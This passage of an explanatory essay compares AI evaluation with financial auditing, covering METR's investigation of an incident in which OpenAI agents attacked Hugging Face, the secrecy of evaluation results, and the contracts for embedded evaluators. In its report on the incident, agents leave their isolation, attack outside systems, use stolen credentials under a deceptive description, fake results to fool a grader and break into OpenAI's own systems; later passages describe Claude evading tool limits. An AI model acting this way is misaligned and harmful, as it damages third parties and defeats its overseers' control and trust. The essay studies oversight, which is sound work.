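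Two METR employees, one of them Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research did the work. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the exercise itself contribute to their behaviour?

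OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought a full investigation should cover causes and remedies, and acknowledged that it could take weeks or months. If Tarn's managers limited the scope of an audit in this way, they could not expect a clean opinion.

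The team planned two days at OpenAI and spent six, over three visits. It received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other. It also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

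METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had turned a shared software store into a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how their exercises were graded. Many agents had impossible exercises. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, so a low score on those exercises would not have measured a model's ability. The agents worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

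The part of the work most like an audit was a check for missing records. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out the gaps in its data, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 from a simpler and broader search. The team then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Tarn's auditor makes a similar check by picking delivery notes in the warehouse and looking for the matching sales in the books. But no standard required METR to make this check, or set 90% as enough.

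Three people can't read 1,300 transcripts in six days when many of them run to millions of words or word fragments. The team gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. An audit firm would have to justify a similar arrangement, such as letting Tarn's sales department summarise the sales invoices. METR noticed no lies from the analysing agents but was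 not confident that it would have caught any.

The records were open to doubt. Agents had inserted faked results into about 7% of the transcripts while experimenting with ways to fool a grader they imagined. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. It also could not rule out later tampering, because agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems after the agreed period ended on 13 July.

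METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. That alone is within the range that Brundage and colleagues guessed an entire audit would cost at their lowest assurance level. At the same daily rate, two months of work would use about $4 million in credits, not counting salaries. It is hard to say whether that would be too much or too little, because nobody has defined how much evidence is enough.

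### Auditors before the rulebook

Financial auditors also began work before there were agreed standards. Most of the American companies that Bourveau and colleagues examined had auditors by 1933. The American accountants' institute began its regular bulletins on accounting principles only in 1939, its members approved general auditing standards in 1948, and FASB was established in 1973. Early auditors relied on custom, company law and their own judgement, and many later rules were responses to their failures, such as the failure to count stock at McKesson & Robbins. On this view, standards begin with improvised checks like METR's.

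The history of financial auditing also shows that an opinion given before standards are agreed can mislead the people who rely on it. In the 1920s, the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, a British shipping line, drew on hidden reserves to report profits while its ships were losing money. The only hint in the accounts was a few words about an adjustment of tax reserves. Prosecutors charged the auditor, Harold Morland, in 1931. Eminent accountants testified that the practice was common, and the jury acquitted him. Morland had broken no agreed rule, but shareholders had misunderstood the profit reported in the accounts he audited.

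Early auditors at least had double-entry bookkeeping, which was already centuries old, and figures in pounds or dollars. AI evaluators have no shared unit of risk. They also have less time, because spending decades learning from failures is too risky if one of them could be a catastrophe.

Accountants have another option that suits AI better. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion, so nobody has to define what a fair picture of the company's finances would be. Tarn's bank might want an accountant to check the 50 largest debts that shops owe Tarn against signed delivery notes. The accountant reports that 48 matched and two did not, and the bank decides whether the mismatches matter.

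METR's Hugging Face investigation had roughly this form, with set questions, separate answers and no verdict on OpenAI as a whole. The match is loose because professional standards also govern these engagements, and they require checks specific enough that different accountants would get much the same findings. Counting matched delivery notes is specific enough, but working out why 700 agents joined an attack is not, since another team might have read the same transcripts differently.

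The reply therefore works well for specific facts and for safeguards. An evaluator can attack a monitoring system and list its weaknesses, or trace 100 messages to their authors, and the results are useful without an agreed definition of acceptable risk. The reply works badly for an overall judgement that a model or developer is safe enough. An investor can rely on a clean audit opinion without seeing the evidence because the standards give the opinion a known meaning. AI evaluations have no such standards, so readers need to see much more of the evidence, including the evidence developers are least willing to publish.

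## Auditors keep secrets too, so why does secrecy matter more in AI?

Professional rules generally bar Tarn's auditor from sharing its working papers without Tarn's consent, and investors trust audits anyway. So when an AI developer redacts most of an evaluator's evidence, the developer's defenders can fairly ask why that is a problem.

The fact that financial auditors keep secrets too is probably the best argument for confidential AI evaluation, and it is partly right. An examiner can keep three things from the public: the evidence, the conclusion, and the terms of the engagement (who pays, what the examiner may look at and who approves the report). Financial auditors normally keep only the evidence secret, and a good deal of law governs their work. In AI evaluation, any of the three may be secret, and there is much less law.

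### Evidence, conclusion and terms

Tarn can't hide its auditor's conclusion, because it has to file the audit report with its annual accounts by a fixed date. The SEC generally refuses accounts that come with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so a bad conclusion soon becomes public, and a missing report also attracts attention. The managers can look for a friendlier auditor, but they have to announce the change.

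Most of the terms are public too. Tarn's contract with its auditor, the engagement letter, usually stays private, but published rules set the terms that matter most to investors. The PCAOB's standards determine what work the auditor must do. Under the U.S. Code, a committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and the partner in charge may not lead the audit for more than five years in a row. Tarn also publishes the fee. Investors can be confident, without seeing the letter, that it doesn't let Tarn's managers edit the auditor's opinion.

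In AI, the public may not know that an evaluation took place. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on unpublished information, and outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Common rules don't fill the gaps in the private contracts either. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings.

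Secret contract terms also make published findings harder to interpret. Suppose two evaluators each report that they found no critical problems with a model, but one was free to publish such problems and the other would have needed the developer's permission. The first evaluator's report is much stronger evidence that the model has no critical problems, but a reader who hasn't seen the contracts can't tell which report that is.

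### What stands behind an auditor's files

An investor who can't see the audit evidence can still read the accounts, which are detailed enough for outsiders to notice when something looks wrong. A rival who knows what bicycle frames cost can ask how Tarn earns twice the usual margin, and a suspicious investor can check Tarn's claims with the shops.

Regulators and courts can also obtain the files. Under the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who refuses without just cause to hand over records subpoenaed by the SEC commits a misdemeanour. The maximum penalties are a $1,000 fine and a year in prison. *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility* (2019), part of the U.S. Code, provides for inspections, investigations and discipline of audit firms, and puts the PCAOB under the SEC's oversight. PCAOB inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits, read the working papers and publish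 the serious failings they find, without naming the clients. Their criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret for a year, and the PCAOB publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then.

An auditor writes each file knowing that a hostile expert may one day read it. A court could order an AI evaluator to hand over its files too, but no inspector routinely reads them, and no general rule sets how much the evaluator must write down.

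An auditor's confidentiality also has a legal limit. In 1995, Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act, which obliges auditors to act on signs of illegality. Suppose Tarn's auditor finds that $300,000 in the books as "freight" was really a bribe to a customs official. The U.S. Code sets out what happens next:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act probably took place and how it affects the accounts, including any likely fines. This duty applies even if the effect on the accounts looks immaterial.
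2. The auditor tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor reports directly to the board if the effect on the accounts is material, nobody at the top has taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure will probably force the auditor to resign or to depart from a standard clean report.
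4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor must either send its own report to the SEC within one more business day or resign. An auditor who resigns must send the report anyway.

If the auditor's report reaches Tarn's board on a Monday, the SEC should therefore know about the bribe by Wednesday. An auditor who resigns must still send the SEC the report. Nobody can privately sue the auditor over what the report says, and the SEC can penalize an auditor who wilfully fails to send it.

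Auditors seldom make Section 10A reports to the SEC. The US General Accounting Office counted only about 30 between 1996 and early 2003. The low count could mean that managers usually give way before a report is required, or that auditors find reasons not to make one.

Federal law gives AI evaluators no comparable way to report concerns. An evaluator who broke a confidentiality clause to warn the government might have to defend the decision in court without immunity like the auditor's. Copying Section 10A would only partly fix this, because much of what would alarm an evaluator is legal, such as a model recognising a test and behaving better during it.

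### Wirecard's missing cash

Some of the figures in a company's accounts also appear in someone else's records. If Tarn reports $3 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank. The Wirecard scandal shows what can happen when an auditor doesn't ask, and how quickly a bank's answer can show whether the money is there.

Wirecard reported large profits from partner companies that supposedly processed card payments for it, mostly in Asia. It said a trustee in Singapore managed the accounts that held much of the money. In 2019, *Financial Times* reporters visited the partners' addresses in the Philippines and found a retired seaman's family living at one of them. The newspaper later reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for three years relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, without getting confirmation directly from the Singapore bank. EY has described the affair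 as an elaborate fraud meant to deceive investors and auditors.

In October 2019, Wirecard hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to clear its name. KPMG reported the following April that it could not verify the revenue Wirecard had claimed from its partner business for 2016 to 2018. By then, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020, both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing its balances had been forged. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within about a week.

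Two short answers from outside the company were stronger evidence than years of paperwork. A bank's confirmation is strong evidence because the bank keeps its own records and normally has nothing to gain from the company's lie. The PCAOB now explicitly requires auditors of US-listed companies to confirm cash held by third parties, or to obtain the evidence directly from the third party's records.

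After the collapse, outsiders could also examine EY's files. The German parliament set up an inquiry and appointed an investigator, Martin Wambach, who criticised EY for missing signs of fraud and relying on managers' assurances. Parliament kept his report secret, but the newspaper *Handelsblatt* published it in 2021. In 2023, the German audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. Investors had already lost their money, but other auditors could see the possible penalties for a badly supported opinion.

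AI evaluators can confirm a few facts with third parties. A cloud company could confirm how many chips a developer had rented, much as a bank confirms a balance, although this would not help with a developer that owned its data centres. But no third party has records that could confirm the most important claims, such as a claim that a model would not resist human control, so the evidence for those comes from the developer's own systems or the evaluator's own tests.

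### Good reasons for secrecy in AI

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. As Anthropic and others argue, it could help criminals or competitors. The danger of misuse has little equivalent in an ordinary audit. Tarn's stock records might help a rival sell bicycles, but a full account of how someone got a model past its safeguards gives readers some of the instructions for doing it again.

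Secrecy can also protect people outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details because they had asked it to and because it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems. It notified each agency involved and briefed the White House, so some of those most affected could compare Anthropic's account with their own records, but ordinary readers had to take its word that the impact was minimal.

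Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for secrecy. Developers spend heavily on their training methods and understandably do not want to share them with competitors. But if a rival copies a developer's way of catching misbehaving agents, the public probably gains. Cotra writes that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. In her experience, even those publications are often too vague for a rival to reproduce the work.

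Evaluators also keep secrets, because test tasks that become public may end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria against gaming. The PCAOB similarly requires financial auditors to make some of their checks unpredictable, so Tarn's managers can't be sure which warehouse will get a visit. But the auditor has little reason to hide the visit from Tarn once it is over, whereas an evaluator who wants to reuse a test may have to keep it secret for years. Even Cotra, who wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, notes that METR did not share its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation.

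All these reasons can justify withholding some evidence, but they rarely justify withholding a conclusion, because a sentence such as "the safeguards were inadequate" would be of little use to an attacker. They are even weaker reasons for keeping contract terms secret. A developer might reasonably keep the price private, but the clause that determines who approves the final report would not much help a terrorist or a rival.

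In practice, a reader who comes to a blacked-out paragraph usually can't tell whether it hides a recipe for an attack or an embarrassment.

### How to read a silence

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why outsiders should assume the worst when someone who could have spoken stays silent.

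Suppose 100 developers each have an evaluator's finding about their safety, and the findings are spread evenly from 0 (most alarming) to 1 (most reassuring). Each developer wants to look as safe as possible and can publish its finding or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one. If they all keep quiet, the public can only assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, the public knows that the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5 and assumes 0.25, so the developers above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this "unravelling", and it happens without any law requiring disclosure.

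Unravelling depends on the public knowing that silent developers had something they could disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains what happens without that knowledge. In the model, a manager sometimes has no information, and investors can't distinguish a manager with nothing to report from one with something to hide. The mathematics is the same if security concerns or a contract prevent a developer from publishing a finding.

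Let *p* be the probability that a developer is free to publish, and let *x* be the score that the public gives to silence. A developer that is free to publish does so if its finding is better than *x*, and otherwise stays silent. The silent developers are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − *p* of all developers are not free to publish, and their findings average 1/2. A further share *px* are free but have findings below *x*, and these average *x*/2. The public's estimate has to match the average of the mixture:

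*x* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *px*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *px*]

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

*px*²/2 + (1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is *x* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a developer is free to publish (*p*) | Score the public gives to silence (*x*) | Silent developers out of 100 | Silent by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71 | 21 |
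| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95 | 5 |

If every developer were free to publish, a developer with an alarming finding of 0.05 couldn't hide it by staying silent. If one developer in ten is unable to publish, it gets a score of 0.24 by staying silent, and if half are unable to, it gets 0.41. A small number of developers with a genuine reason for silence can therefore provide cover for a larger number without one, as in the top row of the table, where ten provide cover for 22.

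The model probably scores silent developers too high, because it assumes that the findings they can't publish are no worse on average than the rest. In AI, the most dangerous findings may also be the most useful to criminals. If the unpublishable findings average 0.3 instead of 0.5, then at *p* = 0.5 a silent developer should score about 0.26, not 0.41.

Real audiences are also less suspicious than the public in the model. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied films that studios didn't show critics before release. These films tended to be worse than average, but they earned more at the American box office than otherwise similar films that critics had seen in advance. Many cinema-goers apparently didn't treat the missing reviews as bad news.

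Publishing the terms would help even if the findings stayed secret. If the public knew which developers were allowed to publish the findings, it could assume the worst about those that didn't and reserve judgement about those that weren't allowed to. Investors can already draw this kind of conclusion about Tarn, because they know it has to publish an audit opinion and would rightly be alarmed if none appeared.

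A developer also helps write its evaluator's contract, and a developer that expects bad results has more reason to ask for a confidentiality clause. If contracts were public, readers could hold such a clause against the developer, which would give developers with nothing to hide a reason to leave it out. This is the same unravelling as before, applied to the contract's terms instead of the findings, and it can't start while contracts are private.

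### The bank supervisor's power

Bank supervision poses the most serious challenge to this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that embedded evaluators report incidents, check whether developers keep their safety commitments, and help assess both the models and how they are trained. He cited as a precedent the "supervisors" whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees.

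Bank supervisors' powers are public because they come from statutes, but the supervisors keep most of their conclusions secret. American examiners grade each bank from 1 to 5, and the bank may not publish its own grade. Regulators generally have to publish formal enforcement orders, but most of their criticism never leads to one. METR, by contrast, published the conclusions of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but left out much of the evidence.

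Banking has a particular reason for secrecy. If regulators announced that a bank was weak, its depositors might all withdraw their money at once and cause it to fail. AI has no close equivalent, because announcing that a model is dangerous generally does not make it more dangerous, although publishing the details of a vulnerability can.

Depositors can manage without seeing the grades partly because the government insures most accounts up to $250,000, and partly because supervisors can act on what they find. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC article, cites Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school. She said examiners at large banks can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its management, and in extreme cases can close it. Amodei's evaluators could investigate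 and report but could not stop a developer from training or releasing a model, which Hill considers a fundamental difference.

Secret supervision can fail even when the supervisor has the power to demand changes. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with the spring of 2023, when regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. These were three of the four largest bank failures in American history, without adjusting for inflation. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers needed to know about the findings, but they learned of them only after the collapse.

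Secrecy also makes supervisors hard to judge. Tahyar (2025), who called for reform of bank supervision in testimony to a House committee, said that most people know little about how it works in practice. Supervisors' willingness to use their powers can also change. In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. A bank's customers would have trouble noticing the effect of such a change because they never saw the criticism.

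Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto, according to 凤凰网科技. They can find a risk the developer missed and make sure the developer knows about it before deciding, but the decision is still the developer's. Hill thought that if a developer could choose its evaluators, control what they saw and ignore their conclusions, the arrangement would look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up tomorrow on its own.

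Secrecy weakens an AI evaluator more than it weakens a bank supervisor. A supervisor who finds a dangerous weakness can order the bank to fix it without saying anything in public. An evaluator can only persuade the developer or warn everybody else, and a contract that restricts publication weakens both options, because a private objection carries more weight when it might become public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five proposed principles for AI legislation. Lawmakers who took up the idea could give evaluators some of a supervisor's power to compel changes, or protect their right to publish. Until lawmakers do either, an evaluator's influence depends largely on what its contract allows it to publish.

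## What may AI evaluators publish, and who decides?

Until recently, the developer decided what evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts that outside evaluators signed before testing unreleased models. Evaluators could publish research based on this work only after OpenAI reviewed it and approved it in writing. OpenAI's confidential information included its unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. Because the terms were confidential, an evaluator who lost a dispute with OpenAI over a passage could not tell readers which clause had decided it.

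In one excerpt, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover noncommercial research on model versions that OpenAI has released to everyone. OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such checks. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the excerpts, since the evaluators weren't free to do so.

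But managers can raise many objections to a report in the name of "factual accuracy". Suppose Tarn's auditor thinks the children's bicycles from last year are worth half of what the managers say. The managers could call this a factual error, and an auditor who needed their written approval would have to persuade them or drop the point.

### Two pledges and a negotiation

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators independence in what they publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised them "employee-like access" on 12 September.

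Anthropic explained what such access would involve when it announced its partnership with Accenture. Evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. Apollo Research argued later that month that meaningful testing required this level of access. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before its release, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

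On 22 September, within ten days of Altman's promise, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, its term for evaluators, that included limits on publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before an evaluator published them, and could request redactions. The delay makes sense for a working attack on a model's safeguards, and security researchers commonly give software companies the same delay. It makes less sense for a flaw in a developer's argument, which nobody can exploit. OpenAI also defined a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and asked developers to state each claim's conditions, assumptions and limits. If they did, evaluators would have fewer of the vague claims that Cotra complained about.

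Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having a developer's employees observe evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers might well prevent leaks, but they would also hear whatever a worried engineer wanted to tell an evaluator. Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

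*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The report may therefore describe bargaining positions that at least one company had already begun to give up.

Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms were getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers about any large cuts.

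Anthropic's right to sign off on reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". A firm that is new to frontier models may well misread what it sees, and a developer is in a good position to notice. But Tarn's managers can point out mistakes in a draft audit report without having the power to block it.

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November study, which shows that a developer can give up its veto over a report and still control most of the information readers need to check it.

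OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of OpenAI's account of their work:

- Apollo Research is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
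- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. Within the agreed access, it sets its own priorities. A second assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce is to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training.

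Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and the description supports his view. However good its work is, Goodfire is more like a consultant hired to improve a company's stock records than an auditor.

The arrangements of METR at Anthropic and of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI differ in several ways that matter to readers.

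| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and approved employees | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
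| Redactions | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in November; it cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for secrecy | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the evaluator say that something was cut? | METR did so in November | Yes, and it may explain the effect on its conclusions | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
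| Waiting period | METR published three weeks after Anthropic announced its access | OpenAI's protocols include a disclosure period | OpenAI receives the report before release, and its protocols include a disclosure period |
| Disputes | Anthropic has no veto over the conclusions | OpenAI's protocols include a process for resolving disputes | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

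### What Apollo may say about OpenAI

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The team will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

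OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo discovers that one training exercise rewarded a model for hiding failed tests in 4% of cases. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the description of the exercise, the 4% figure and the transcripts if they are confidential. Readers would then learn that some training rewarded concealment and that OpenAI had the supporting evidence removed, but not whether the problem affected 4% of cases or 40%.

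This is still a real protection, because readers learn whether the finding was favourable. But a finding can be both confidential and unfavourable. If an evaluator finds that a particular monitoring tool misses a particular kind of deception, OpenAI has a good security reason to keep that quiet and an equally obvious commercial one. The rule depends on OpenAI's reason for asking, which readers can't observe.

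A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo may publish information from conversations with them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for nine days during training, Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo can also publish it without OpenAI's confirmation if it finds a nine-day gap in the monitoring logs, although OpenAI can still ask for redactions. If OpenAI declines to attest and the logs are inconclusive, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

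How much readers learn then depends largely on how specific Apollo can be. They learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined to attest to one matter," but "OpenAI declined to attest that its monitoring ran throughout training" strongly suggests that the monitoring lapsed. Even the second statement could have an innocent explanation, because a company may refuse to sign a statement it can't verify.

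There is a fair case for the attestation rule. An engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and a request for a formal statement makes the company check. It also puts the company on record, so if the monitoring turns out to have been off, a false attestation will be much harder to explain than an engineer's loose remark.

Financial auditors require a similar attestation. Before Tarn's auditor signs the opinion, Tarn's managers must sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have handed over all the financial records and disclosed any fraud they know of. The letter supplements the auditor's other evidence but can't replace it. Under the PCAOB's rules, a refusal to sign is a scope limitation, which rules out a clean opinion and ordinarily leads the auditor to disclaim an opinion or resign. If OpenAI refuses to provide an attestation, the only certain result is that Apollo may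 mention the refusal.

Apollo's contact with employees is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to approach Apollo under that rule. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can request statements about things they learn informally.

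Apollo Research may now publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which is the clearest improvement over the 2025 contracts. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency". Readers can then at least give its conclusions less weight to account for the restrictions.

### What Transluce may not publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and may request the redaction of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Read literally, that phrase covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator could learn, including the findings. Transluce doesn't mention a rule like Apollo's against removing a finding because it is unfavourable, but it has the right to say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its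 conclusions.

Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about OpenAI's internal models, although it will have access to at least one. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive behaviour in a released model and 50% in an internal one. Its public report could include only the first figure, which would be accurate but would mislead readers about how well OpenAI can judge its newest systems. The pilot is meant to find out how well the tests capture bad behaviour, so this restriction may leave the most important part of the answer unpublished.

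The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. Disputes about access or redactions can also reach the committee. It is a bit like the audit committee of independent directors at Tarn. It can question OpenAI's managers about the internal model, which is much better than nobody knowing the findings. But Tarn's shareholders also get the auditor's opinion, so they don't rely on the audit committee alone.

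Transluce has a good way to handle missing access. It can request more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's report will list what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI withholds the transcripts from one stage of training, readers will know that OpenAI withheld them. Transluce will also document its conditions under AEF-1, the early professional standard for outside evaluations.

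### METR's statement about redactions

Readers of a redacted report need to know whether the missing parts would change its conclusions. METR tried to address this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a "redaction summary statement" near the top, METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

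The companies could withhold non-public facts about themselves, but they couldn't stop METR from publishing its conclusions. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and, in response to their comments, made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. It didn't need their approval to publish, and it contrasts this with earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

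The statement works rather like an unqualified opinion on the redactions, and METR writes that it would have used a "qualified" version if the cuts had mattered more. The statement's value depends on a judgement that METR calls subjective, because METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, without any note in the text. A reader who disagrees with METR about what matters can't recover those details.

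Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. None of the four named companies did, but a reader can't rule out that a fifth joined and withdrew. A company that disliked what METR was finding would have had the most reason to leave. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

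METR reported all these weaknesses itself, and its own account is the main source for criticism of the procedure. But a clean redaction statement covers only what METR saw and readers did not, so it leaves out anything a company never showed METR. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to evaluators and to the public.

### When the evaluator could not look

Redacting a report doesn't reduce what the evaluator knows. An auditor who has counted every bicycle at Tarn has full evidence about the stock, even though the count stays in a private file, so the audit has no scope limitation. It would have one if the auditor couldn't enter the warehouse and so lacked that evidence.

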